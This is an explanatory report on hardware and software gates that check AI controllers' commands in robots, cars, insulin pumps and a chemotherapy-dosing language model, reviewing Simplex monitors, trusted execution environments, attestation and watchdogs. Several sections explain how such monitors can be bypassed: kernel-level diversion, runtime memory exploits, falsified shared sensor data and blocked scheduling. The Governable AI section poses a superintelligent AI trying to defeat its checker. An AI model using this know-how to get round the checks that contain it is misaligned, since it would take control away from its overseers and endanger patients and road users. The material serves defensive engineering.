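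The reading of 1.02 shows a weakness in this monitor, which checks only the present state and so hands over control after the state has crossed the line. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires a one-step prediction. They left it out because time and computing power were limited, because the ellipsoid lies well inside the true recoverable set, and because no command pushed the pendulum out of the true set in their experiments. In simulations that started along the ellipsoid's boundary and varied the model's parameters by 5%, the fallback recovered from every starting point.

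A state at 1.02 was therefore probably still recoverable. The omission is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it makes the protection depend on a margin of unknown size. The boundary appears safe in the simulations, although they do not measure how far past it a single bad command could push the pole. A stronger motor or more time between checks would use up more of the margin.

### When one step ahead is too short

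Adding the missing prediction would not necessarily restore the guarantee. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a wheeled robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers inject faults. In 4,000 simulated runs, the robot moved according to the same equations that the monitor used for its predictions. Looking one 50 ms step ahead was enough to keep it within the limit every time. The real robot, whose behaviour those equations only approximate, did much worse:

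| Prediction | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

Only the 15-step prediction kept the robot within 1 metre in every configuration. A more realistic simulation, which included wheel slip and sensor noise, had suggested that 10 steps would be enough. The longer prediction is a safety margin found by trial and error, so it may need adjusting for another robot or a wetter pavement. The proof that one step is enough is still correct, but only for the mathematical model of the robot.

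### The rover

The second system that Nesti and colleagues built is a small rover that drives itself along a corridor course of about 20 metres. It is hard to write equations for everything a rover might hit, so the monitor uses distances from a lidar instead of an index. The distances define three zones around the rover:

| Zone | What the safe controller does |
|---|---|
| Outer | Caps speed at 1.5 m/s |
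| Middle | Caps speed at 1 m/s |
| Innermost | Stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop |

In the outer two zones, the network keeps steering and the safe controller only reduces the speed slightly. Zheng and colleagues call this shielding, as opposed to switching.

The system runs on a 100 ms cycle because the lidar delivers ten scans a second. At the rover's top speed of about 3 m/s, it travels 30 centimetres between scans. The researchers tested the forward zones by commanding the rover to drive towards a wall at nearly full speed, and it stopped without hitting the wall. When they threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle.

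In ordinary runs, the network's output never exceeds 1 m/s, so the two speed caps don't take effect. The researchers imitated an attack by doubling the output, which allowed speeds of up to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave and came close enough to the walls to enter the outer and middle zones. The caps slowed it, and it finished the course without an emergency stop.

This run is the best test of the caps, but it also undermines the design's assumption that the network cannot command more than 1 m/s. The corridor is about 2 metres wide, and the researchers kept the side zones small to avoid constant false stops. They argued that small zones were safe partly because of the speed limit. An attacker who can double the speed removes that limit, and one successful run is weak evidence that the zones are large enough without it.

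### Two domains on one chip

In both systems, the network and the monitor share a single chip, which avoids the weight and power consumption of a second computer. A type-1 hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the processor, divides the chip into two virtual machines and gives each its own processor cores, memory and devices. On the pendulum, the network runs under Linux on three cores, while the monitor and fallback run under a small real-time operating system on the fourth. The Linux side has no access to the motor and can only send its proposed command to the other virtual machine, so every command passes through the gate.

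The rover's safe side is much larger. It runs a stripped-down Linux and ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software that, according to Nesti and colleagues, sometimes behaved unexpectedly. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. The simulated attack also did not test the separation between the two sides, because the researchers changed a multiplier that the network's side was built to accept and did not try to break through the hypervisor.

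These demonstrations show that a monitor, a fallback and a neural network can work together on one chip within a 4 ms cycle, and that a monitor can contain some of a network's errors without analyzing the network. They cannot establish a failure rate, because the networks were tiny, the surroundings were simple and the paper describes only a few runs. Three of the seven authors have a financial stake in Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor, so an independent replication would be valuable.

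### What a cautious estimate costs

Nobody knows the exact recoverable set, so designers use an estimate that should lie entirely inside it. If the estimate is too small, the monitor takes control from the AI even when the fallback could still have recovered the system later. These needless handovers are the Simplex version of false blocks.

The loss grows quickly with the number of quantities in the state. If the pendulum's ellipsoid reached only half as far as the true boundary in each of its four dimensions, it would contain (1/2)⁴, or one sixteenth, of the recoverable states. If the car's monitor were set for a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 6 because the road might be wet, the distance required at 30 m/s, including the margin, would rise from 87.5 to 125 metres. On a dry road, the monitor would then brake at clear distances between those figures even though the car could still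 stop safely.

Jäger and colleagues reduce this drawback by using information about the current situation. Before the robot drives, they calculate a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. While it drives, the monitor combines only the sets for bends that the robot could meet before it recovers. Similarly, a car with reliable evidence of a dry road could use the 87.5 metres.

The resulting set is never smaller than one that must work for every bend, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the bend. The robot can miss a sharp turn if it estimates curvature from many points along its path, but noise causes false alarms if it uses only a few. The researchers used the larger number on the real robot, accepting some risk of missing a turn to get fewer false alarms.

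They also gave the monitor two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from more situations and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, the pair let the main controller drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a handover, compared with 0.41 for the slow fallback alone and 0.39 for the fast one. Average recovery time was 2.5 seconds with the pair, 2.8 with the slow fallback and 2.3 with the fast one. These gains are modest, and on the real robot with a 10-step prediction, the pair broke the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions, while the single fallbacks never broke it in 86. With a 12-step prediction, the pair protected a neural network on three runs around an urban test track, stepping in about once per run. The robot strayed at most 0.41 metres.

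### Letting the monitor use the AI's outputs

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces needless stops by giving the monitor some of the AI's own results. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a simple lidar detector checks for obstacles that the AI has missed. At each distance, the detector is certain to find obstacles above a height determined by geometry. If the AI misses a dangerous obstacle, the monitor stops the car. But the detector has no information about lanes, so the monitor also stops the car for obstacles parked in the next lane.

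In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor takes the lane boundaries from the AI. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. The researchers ran each design ten times in each of two simulated scenes, with the AI's obstacle detection disabled in effect:

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
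|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The monitor can also report the missed obstacle back to the planner, which may then have time to steer around it. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. The driving model in the first simulator could not accept such reports, so the researchers have not tested communication in both directions together. All the tests used stationary obstacles and working sensors.

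Bansal and colleagues prove that a separate monitor can use the outputs of an AI function and still protect against missed obstacles, provided that function and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. The monitor may not use anything that obstacle detection relies on, because a single fault could then cause errors in both.

Synergistic Simplex, the newer design, is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose, for example, that a lane error causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor 50% of the time. With both faults present, the formulas in the proof give a crash probability of 10% for Perception Simplex, 32.5% for Synergistic Simplex and 55% with no monitor.

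How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. In the driving tests, one end-to-end model detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, but glare or an unfamiliar scene could plausibly spoil both.

### Failures that the AI and the monitor share

A similar objection to every Simplex system is that whatever makes the AI fail may disable the monitor too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The rover's lidar, for example, supplies data to both the network and the monitor. If it reports that a wall 1 metre away is 3 metres away, the network may keep the rover moving and the monitor will not intervene. Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a detector for sensor faults but did not build one.

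As with the car's backup steering unit, a small share of faults with a common cause can account for most failures. Suppose that an AI issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and that the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. If 5% of the dangerous commands come from sensor faults that also make the monitor miss them, one gets through about every 20,000 hours, and improving the monitor's algorithm would barely change that rate.

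Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured the problem in a simulated electricity grid, where a gate checked proposed actions against the same data that the AI used. When an attacker subtly falsified the data, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, despite a standard test for bad data. A second gate, which also used readings from meters that the attacker could not reach, approved 3.1%. It wrongly rejected 22% of the safe requests tested, all of which were close to the limit and therefore the hardest to judge. Attacks designed to defeat the second gate got 20% of unsafe requests through. The percentages would differ for a car or a pump, but independent evidence helped much more than checking the shared data for inconsistencies.

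A hypervisor can contain a software fault on the network's side, but if the network, monitor and fallback share a chip, they all stop when it overheats or loses power, and the pole falls. Putting the monitor on a second board with its own power supply removes this shared point of failure, but the extra weight and bulk may be too much for a small drone.

Writing the monitor's software separately is not enough to make it independent. Xia cites experiments in which separately developed programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, argue that dividing a system into modules does not show that the modules fail independently. Engineers still have to analyse the sensors, hardware, data and development tools that the modules share. For the same reason, *Physical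 AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards together as well as one by one.

The objection limits what Simplex can do, but many AI errors have nothing to do with a bad sensor or a failing power supply. The rover's doubled speed was one such error, and the monitor contained it using the same lidar as the network. For the remaining errors, the monitor needs at least one source of information that the AI's inputs cannot corrupt, which need not be a second sensor. For example, an insulin pump's cap on insulin on board relies on the pump's own count of units delivered, so it still limits an overdose when the glucose sensor reads far too high.

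## What trusted hardware adds to a gate

Independent data does not help a gate if other software can change the gate's code or bypass it. Long before TEEs existed, engineers dealt with this problem by building safety checks into circuits that no program controlled. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, left out such circuits and relied on software, and the machine gave several patients massive radiation overdoses.

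### The Therac-25

The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter weakened and evened out the X-rays. This electron beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a huge overdose.

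Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that manufacturers traditionally prevented this with electromechanical interlocks, switches and circuits that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks. The same computer moved the turntable and checked its position.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine severely overdosed six people. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software did not apply the correction to every setting. The machine stopped with an unexplained error code and a reading that suggested an underdose, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the treatment.

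Leveson and Turner (1993) point out in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that an earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error as the Therac-25 but injured nobody, because its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. This is close to a natural experiment, since the same fault was present in machines with different hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After the accidents, inspectors could not establish high confidence in the code for two critical functions. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* gives this as a reason for adding interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

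No attacker took part in these accidents, so the newer kinds of trusted hardware would not have prevented them. Secure boot would have accepted the faulty program as AECL's own, and a TEE would have protected the faulty check from alteration. The Therac-20's patients were safer because a second check worked independently of the program. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and that engineers still often replace interlocks with software or put the remaining interlocks under software control.

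### What each kind of hardware protects

An interlock works for conditions that a switch can sense. It cannot calculate insulin on board or stopping distance, so most gates need a processor, and the processor's software needs its own protection.

A safety microcontroller is a small, separate processor for critical functions. It often has two cores that run the same instructions and a circuit that compares their results. This comparison catches random hardware faults but not a programming error that both cores execute. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys and records the software the main processor has loaded.

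| Protection | What it protects | When it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | One physical condition, such as a part being in position | Continuously, without software | Conditions that a simple circuit can't sense |
| Safety microcontroller | The gate's calculations, from faults elsewhere | Continuously | Errors in its own program, malicious updates |
| Secure boot | The authenticity of the software | At start-up | Changes in memory afterwards |
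| TPM | Keys and the record of loaded software | At start-up and on request | It records bad software but doesn't stop it |
| TEE | The gate's code and data, from the operating system on the same chip | While the gate runs | Errors in the gate, false inputs, loss of power |

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that some TEEs also encrypt data before storing it in memory. A gate needs this secrecy mainly for its keys. The cap on a patient's insulin doesn't need to be secret, but nobody should be able to raise it without permission.

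Definitions of a trusted execution environment (TEE) vary. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) collects several, including one that specifies the integrity of code and data and another that requires only more security and privacy than the main operating system offers. A designer therefore has to find out which protections a particular chip provides, especially whether it can reserve a motor's control port for the gate.

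### Secure boot and attestation step by step

Both techniques rely on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. The manufacturer signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to forge one.

Secure boot then works as a chain:

1. At power-on, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. This program is the root of trust, because nothing checks it.
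2. It calculates the hash of the next program, the bootloader, and checks the manufacturer's signature on that hash.
3. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system, or the TEE's own small system, checks the gate and its rules before loading them.

If a check fails, the chain stops. On an insulin pump, this fail-closed default means no insulin, so the device needs a backup, such as an earlier version of the software. But an earlier version may contain a known flaw and still carry a valid signature, so the device also has to track which versions it may accept.

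A TPM adds a record of what loaded. For each program, it updates a stored value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the program)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a malicious program that loads later can't erase the evidence of its own loading. Attestation lets another computer inspect this record:

1. The other computer, called the verifier, sends a random number.
2. The hardware signs that number together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip.
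3. The verifier checks the signature and the number, which shows that the reply is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
4. It compares the record with a list of approved software and, if they match, grants a permission or releases a key.

In a car, the verifier could be the brake controller, which would accept commands from the gate's computer only after a successful check. The controller could not repeat the check for every command because remote attestation is too slow. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) puts one round at more than 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels more than 6 metres.

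Neither technique verifies that the software stays intact after loading. An attacker who exploits a memory error can change what a running program does without changing the file whose hash the device checked. In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) therefore consider secure boot ineffective against such attacks and put their check in a TEE.

### The gate as the only path to the actuator

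A planner that can write to the motor directly can bypass even a well-protected gate. Arm TrustZone, a TEE built into many phone and embedded processors, can prevent this. The processor runs in either a secure or a normal state. It operates a motor by writing to particular memory addresses, and the chip can reserve those addresses for the secure state. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) describes how this works on small microcontrollers. The chip always starts in the secure state, and the start-up code assigns chosen devices to that state. If normal software later tries to cross the boundary, the hardware raises a fault that secure code handles. With the gate in the secure state and the AI's software in the normal state, the AI's software can reach the motor only through the gate.

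*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan, 2019) describes a gate of this general kind, built for a small rover running Linux. A checker in the trusted execution environment examined each wheel command and either ignored a bad one or replaced it with a predetermined safe command. Hasan suggests ignoring bad commands on an infusion pump but warns that a moving vehicle may crash if the checker ignores commands for long.

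However, the code that diverted commands to the checker was part of the Linux kernel. An attacker with control of the kernel could presumably bypass the checker in the TEE by removing that code and writing to the motors directly, unless the chip also reserved the motor connection for the secure side.

Reserving a port on one chip also does not protect a network that several computers share. In many cars, the brake controller receives messages over shared wires on which any connected computer can transmit. Either the gate needs its own wire to the brakes, or the brake controller has to reject messages that lack the gate's cryptographic signature. This restriction should apply only to commands from software, because the driver's brake pedal must keep working regardless of the gate.

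Checking commands also takes time. Hasan's checker added about 20 milliseconds to each control task on average and up to 43 in the worst case. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) describes a later system with a similar design. Checking all four of a rover's commands made its control task take 261 milliseconds, past its 200-millisecond deadline, so the system checks a random subset instead, such as two of the four.

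Random checks may deter an attacker, but they violate the requirement that the system always consult the gate. If the choice is uniform and an attacker falsifies one command in each cycle, half of the false commands get through. The attacker has about a 3% chance of escaping detection for five cycles, or one second. A rover can usually tolerate a bad wheel command for a fifth of a second, but one false command to a syringe pump could deliver an overdose. Random checks therefore suit only actuators that can do little harm with a single false command.

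### CyFence and the anti-lock brake

Longari and colleagues show that a check inside a TEE can be much faster if it is simple enough. They applied CyFence to an anti-lock braking system, which repeatedly adjusts the brakes to keep wheel slip at the level that gives the best grip. Slip ranges from 0, when the wheel rolls freely, to 1, when it is locked, and the controller in their test aims for 0.12.

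CyFence leaves the ordinary controller outside the TEE. The TEE holds the sensor inputs and fixed parameters, a check on the result and a recovery procedure. Moving the whole controller inside would make the protected code larger and harder to verify, and every controller update would open a route into the TEE. The researchers add that this objection is especially strong for machine-learning controllers, so the gate should run inside the TEE while the AI stays outside.

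The check relies on the fact that a stable controller brings the slip towards its target at a predictable rate. The permitted range narrows with time t:

limits = target ± e^(−ωξt)

Here ω describes how quickly the system responds, and ξ describes how strongly it damps oscillations. If ωξ were 5 per second, the upper limit would be about 0.49 after 0.2 seconds and 0.20 after 0.5 seconds. A wheel close to locking would cross the limit early, while a small deviation could stay within it for longer.

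In simulation, the researchers changed the controller's target and measured how far the car travelled while slowing from 35 to 5 m/s. When CyFence detected a problem, it switched to an unmodified backup controller that the attacker could not reach.

| Slip target | Distance without CyFence | Distance with CyFence | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | 62.87 m | 62.87 m | None |
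| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 63.56 m | 0.88 s |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 64.20 m | 0.29 s |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 63.87 m | 0.18 s |

The worst attack added almost 28 metres without CyFence and 1 metre with it. The attack that took longest to detect was nearly harmless.

Unlike a strict gate, CyFence in the brake test compared the measured slip with the limits, so it detected an attack only after the wheels had responded. The controller runs every 5 milliseconds, so about 35 cycles passed before CyFence detected the worst attack. That delay is acceptable for a wheel, which can regain its grip, but not for an insulin pump, because a dose can't be withdrawn once it is delivered.

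The researchers timed the software separately on a development board. Entering and leaving the TEE took 12 microseconds in total. The full overhead was 27 microseconds, or 0.5% of the 5-millisecond cycle, with a precomputed table for the limits, and 502 microseconds, or 10%, when the software calculated the limits each time. The researchers call both overheads negligible, but 10% of the cycle could matter on a processor with other work to do.

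The braking distances come from a simulation, so nobody has yet tested the complete system on a car. The simplified limits also ignore uncertainty about the vehicle's behaviour, which could cause false alarms on an unusual road surface. A false alarm would do little harm in this design because the backup controller brakes just as well. A bigger weakness is that CyFence treats readings from the car's network as trustworthy, so an attacker who falsifies the wheel speed could mislead both the controller and the check. The TEE does not prevent this kind of shared-data failure, which Xia measured in the simulated electricity grid.

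### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate meant to stop a much stronger adversary, an AI with unlimited intelligence that wants to cause a catastrophe. The AI runs on one computer. A separate controller with a TPM sits between that computer and the actuators, and runs a deterministic checker that compares every command with a set of rules. For example, if the commanded steering angle exceeds the maximum for the current speed, the checker reduces it to that maximum.

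Experts or regulators write the rules in restricted, near-natural language, and software translates them into a form the checker can execute. An offline terminal signs each rule file with a private key held in a USB device, and the design can require several officials to sign. The checker loads only rules with a valid signature, and the controller's trusted boot process verifies the checker. The operating system gives only the checker access to the sensor and actuator ports. In tests, the prototype did not run an altered checker or open an altered rule file, and it blocked another program that tried to open the actuator port.

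A second experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, to find routes across grid maps with some squares blocked. For each map size, the researchers generated ten random maps and ran the model ten times on each.

| Map size | Success without the checker | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

The model found the routes, while the checker rejected each illegal step and explained the violation, and the model tried again until it proposed a legal one. The perfect scores therefore reflect the checker, its feedback and repeated attempts together, and a moving car can't wait for repeated attempts. A checker that stopped at the first illegal step would have prevented the violation but would probably have left most of the 7 × 7 journeys unfinished.

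The sample is also small. If all 100 runs on a map size were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. If runs on the same map tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten trials, and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

### Testing the "unbreakable" claim

Wang and colleagues also give a formal proof and describe the mechanism as unbreakable under its premises. The proof is short. Let A(s) be the set of acceptable commands in state s. One premise is that there is a rule set q for which the checker turns any command c into an acceptable one:

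check(c, q, s) ∈ A(s) for every c and s

The signatures show that the checker and rules on the controller are the ones that people signed. If those are the right checker and the rule set q, every command that comes out is acceptable. However, the signatures are not evidence that q is adequate.

For many machines, the hardest part is writing adequate rules. A limit on steering angle is easy to write, but a rule such as "Do not move while someone may be under the car" requires a way to decide whether someone may be there, and the proof assumes that the controller has the true state. Wang and colleagues say that the completeness of the rules is outside their scope, and people can update the rules as they learn. But signing the rules would not have helped Cruise's car if those rules had told it to pull over after a side impact.

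The design also assumes there are no physical attacks, though anyone who can open the car or the pump could still carry one out. This assumption is common in computer security, but it is less reasonable when the adversary has unlimited intelligence and might persuade a person to connect a cable.

The integrity premise is the weakest of the three. The signature checks happen when the controller loads the software, and the proof assumes that the software doesn't change after that. Longari and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit a memory error once the software is running. The prototype's controller runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code, and it must be able to receive commands from the AI. Wang and colleagues assume an adversary that can find every vulnerability, so a single exploitable flaw along that command path would be enough to break this premise.

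They reply that the checker can be small enough to test exhaustively or verify formally. That may be true, but the restriction on the actuator port depends on the whole Linux kernel. Some of the rule engines they suggest, such as Drools, are also large general-purpose programs. The published port restriction identifies the port by its file name, so an intruder with administrator rights on the controller could probably create a second name for the same port. A stricter version could reserve the port in hardware, as TrustZone does, and keep Linux out of the trusted computing base.

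Finally, the default needs more work. The checker can replace a rejected command with "no operation", which sends nothing to the actuators. On the grid this leaves the piece where it is, but a moving car keeps its last throttle and steering settings. The framework lets rules specify a different replacement, so a rule could make the car brake instead. But the prototype's checker acts only when it receives a command, so it needs its own timer and fallback controller to stop the car if the AI crashes and sends nothing.

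### Ethical Hyper-Velocity and the vincristine dose

Sharma's Ethical Hyper-Velocity design builds the gate into the process a language model uses to write its answer. It targets the delay between a change in policy and its enforcement. In the main example, a hypothetical FDA order halves the children's dose limit for vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. A hospital system that needed 14 days to update its AI advisers would keep recommending doses based on the old limit during that time.

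A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words and numbers. At each step, it gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Sharma's gate compiles the policy into a list of the tokens allowed at each point and sets the score of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero. Suppose that only three doses are possible:

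| Next token | Score | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 4.2% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 11.4% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 84.4% | 0% |

The model cannot output a dose of 1.5, no matter how high a probability it assigns to that number. A real model usually writes a number as several tokens, so the gate has to track the digits already written.

The mask changes the model's answer without correcting whatever led to it. If the model chose 1.5 because it had confused two patients, 0.75 may be wrong as well. The design can also refer a case to a human, which would be reasonable when the mask removes over 95% of the probability.

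The gate runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Because remote attestation is slow, the hardware confirms the current policy once every 60 seconds, and the gate relies on that result in between. If more than 60 seconds pass without a successful renewal, the gate denies every action. Sharma argues that halting is always better than acting under an outdated policy in regulated, safety-critical settings. That is reasonable for software that advises a doctor, who can still prescribe without it, but it would be wrong for a ventilator. Anyone who can block the network connection can also cause a halt.

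A new policy that arrives just after a renewal may have to wait up to 59 seconds. Sharma assumes 5,000 copies of the AI, each making 100 recommendations an hour:

500,000 ÷ 3,600 × 59 ≈ 8,194 actions under the outdated policy

With a 14-day delay, the total rises from 8,194 actions to 168 million. That is a factor of about 20,500, or a little over four orders of magnitude, rather than the five Sharma describes. Both totals count all recommendations, most of which would not involve vincristine. At the 0.03% violation rate that Sharma assumes elsewhere, the 8,194 actions would include two or three dangerous doses. An emergency signal could cut the wait to under a second.

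These figures describe a design. The enforcement delay of less than a millisecond is a target, and Sharma lists measuring it on real hardware as future work. The formal evidence comes from model checking, in which software explores every state that a simplified model can reach. The check covered 324 distinct states and found no way for a forbidden action to receive permission. The model had one agent and three actions, one of them simply labelled "unsafe dosage". The result supports the logic for handling policy updates and lost connections, but it can't show that the rules would recognise an unsafe dose.

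### Where the mask runs, and which doses it allows

The description of the design is inconsistent about where masking happens. In the main diagram, the language model runs on an untrusted graphics processor (GPU), which sends its raw scores to the gate in protected CPU memory for masking. In the discussion of performance, the CPU sends a mask prepared in advance to the GPU, which applies it there to avoid delays from the CPU's security measures.

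The guarantee depends on which processor applies the mask. If the protected CPU applies it and releases the answer, compromised software on the GPU can change the scores but can't produce a forbidden dose. If the GPU applies the mask, such software could ignore it and write 1.5. Sharma refers to a secure GPU memory buffer, and some GPUs have their own TEE, but if the mask is applied there, attestation would have to cover both the GPU and the software that applies the mask. It would be simpler for the protected CPU to check the finished order again before it goes to the pharmacy or pump.

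Even a perfectly placed mask enforces only the written limits. In Sharma's sample audit record, the permitted range runs from 0 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre. A dose of zero would pass, although it would leave the child's cancer untreated. A dose of 0.75 would also pass if the child's record gave a body surface area of 1.6 square metres when the true figure was 0.8, and the child would receive 1.2 milligrams instead of 0.6. Sharma acknowledges that the system would carry out a permitted but harmful action and sign a compliance record for it. That signature could make the mistake harder to notice, because staff may take it as evidence that the dose was right.

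Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that a deterministic checker outside a software agent's model can guarantee that forbidden actions do not run, and that training the model cannot guarantee this. They describe the checker's guarantee as authorization security and state that it does not prevent harm from permitted actions. On a drug pump, much of the danger comes from permitted actions, because the right dose for one patient can be an overdose for another.

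### What manufacturers use and what regulators require

Hardware interlocks have been common in dangerous machinery for decades. Safety microcontrollers are common in car brakes, steering and airbags, and many vehicle computers use secure boot. Longari and colleagues note that TEEs are also widely used in phones and other embedded devices, mainly to protect keys and personal or financial data. The three largest cloud companies offer the server versions that Sharma's design needs, at a price 10 to 20% higher than that of ordinary machines.

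A chip can have a TEE without running a gate in it. All the TEE-based gates described here are research prototypes or proposals. Hasan and Mohan tested theirs on a rover, a flight controller, a robot arm and a syringe pump, and wrote in 2023 that most such systems had no mechanism for checking commands. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies building AI-controlled machines still concentrate on accuracy and cost and often add security as an afterthought. It is unclear whether any pump or car on sale uses a TEE to gate an AI, partly because manufacturers seldom publish such details.

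The main cybersecurity rules do not specifically require a trusted execution environment (TEE). UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber risks and protect vehicles against a list of threats. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected medical devices to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. A manufacturer can try to meet both requirements without a TEE. A narrower national rule or the conditions for a particular product might still require one.

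A safety microcontroller is usually the simpler choice when there is room for a second processor, because its separation from the AI is easier to inspect. A TEE is more useful when the gate has to share a chip with the software it checks.

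## Making sure that the safe action runs

A TEE can keep a gate's code unaltered without ensuring that the code runs. The three traditional aims of computer security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. In WashU's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers*, the computer scientist Ning Zhang explains that most research neglects availability because a blocked credit card does less harm than a stolen one. Availability matters more in a self-driving car at 80 mph, where the passengers need the brakes to respond.

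Standard TEEs provide confidentiality and integrity, but the main operating system often still decides when the protected code runs. Habeeb and Chen (2026) point out in *Ringmaster* that TEE designs offering a full range of operating-system services rely on the untrusted system for scheduling, so an intruder who controls that system can delay or kill a protected program. Integrity alone can still block an action, because a gate that never runs approves nothing. But an active safe state, such as braking to a controlled stop, also needs its code to run on time, which integrity can't guarantee.

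The claim about scheduling is the most open to challenge, because it depends on the software as well as the chip. Arm processors with TrustZone typically have a timer that only the secure side can configure, and secure code can use it to regain control of the processor. Intel's SGX, another TEE, leaves scheduling to the ordinary operating system. Habeeb and Chen found few products that use a TEE to guarantee availability. Most products with a TEE seem to use it for secure boot or cryptography.

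### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Computer scientists use "safety property" in a narrow sense, for a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "insulin on board never exceeds 5 units". A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as "after a refusal, the car eventually brakes".

Fred Schneider's theory of enforceable security policies, published in 2000, covers monitors that watch a program and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce a requirement that the car eventually brake because, as with Ray's payment that must eventually be confirmed, there is never a moment when the car has definitely failed to do so. Stopping the program would only ensure that the car never brakes.

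A deadline such as "the car starts braking within 100 ms of a refusal" is formally a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment. But a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

A gate that can issue its own commands can meet the deadline if it runs early enough. If the deadline is 100 ms after the refusal, and preparing and sending the brake command takes 20 ms, the gate must take control within 80 ms of the refusal. To do that, it needs a clock that other software can't change, a way to take the processor from that software, and a brake command that works without it.

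### A fault that forges nothing

Suppose a fault halts the main processor and the gate running on it. No commands are forged or altered, the gate's code is intact, and its keys are still secret.

If an infusion pump's motor needs a new electrical pulse for every step, the infusion stops almost at once when the processor halts. For insulin, that is tolerable for the first few hours. But if the processor switches an output on to start the motor and off to stop it, a halt between those two commands leaves the pump running. So even "do not act" requires more than integrity, because the actuator must also stop when commands stop arriving.

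With the earlier values, a car at 30 m/s needs 87.5 metres to stop, including the margin. If it has 100 metres of clear road when the processor halts, it uses up the spare 12.5 metres in about 0.4 seconds. After that, even a perfect brake command would arrive too late to preserve the margin.

### Watchdogs

The oldest remedy is a watchdog timer, a counter that runs separately from the program. The program must reset the counter at regular intervals. If the counter runs out, the watchdog restarts the processor or switches an output to a preset state. Watchdogs are common in commercial microcontrollers.

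A watchdog with a 50 ms limit may take the full 50 ms to detect that the processor has halted, during which the car travels 1.5 metres. If the processor then takes 400 ms to restart, the car covers another 12 metres before any software can brake. Wiring the watchdog to a separate brake controller avoids the wait for a restart, but unless that controller can also steer, the car can only stop in a straight line.

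A watchdog needs its own clock and, if it must survive a power fault, its own power supply. The signal that resets it has to come from the gate itself, because a background routine may keep sending the signal after the gate hangs. Malicious software can also keep sending it deliberately.

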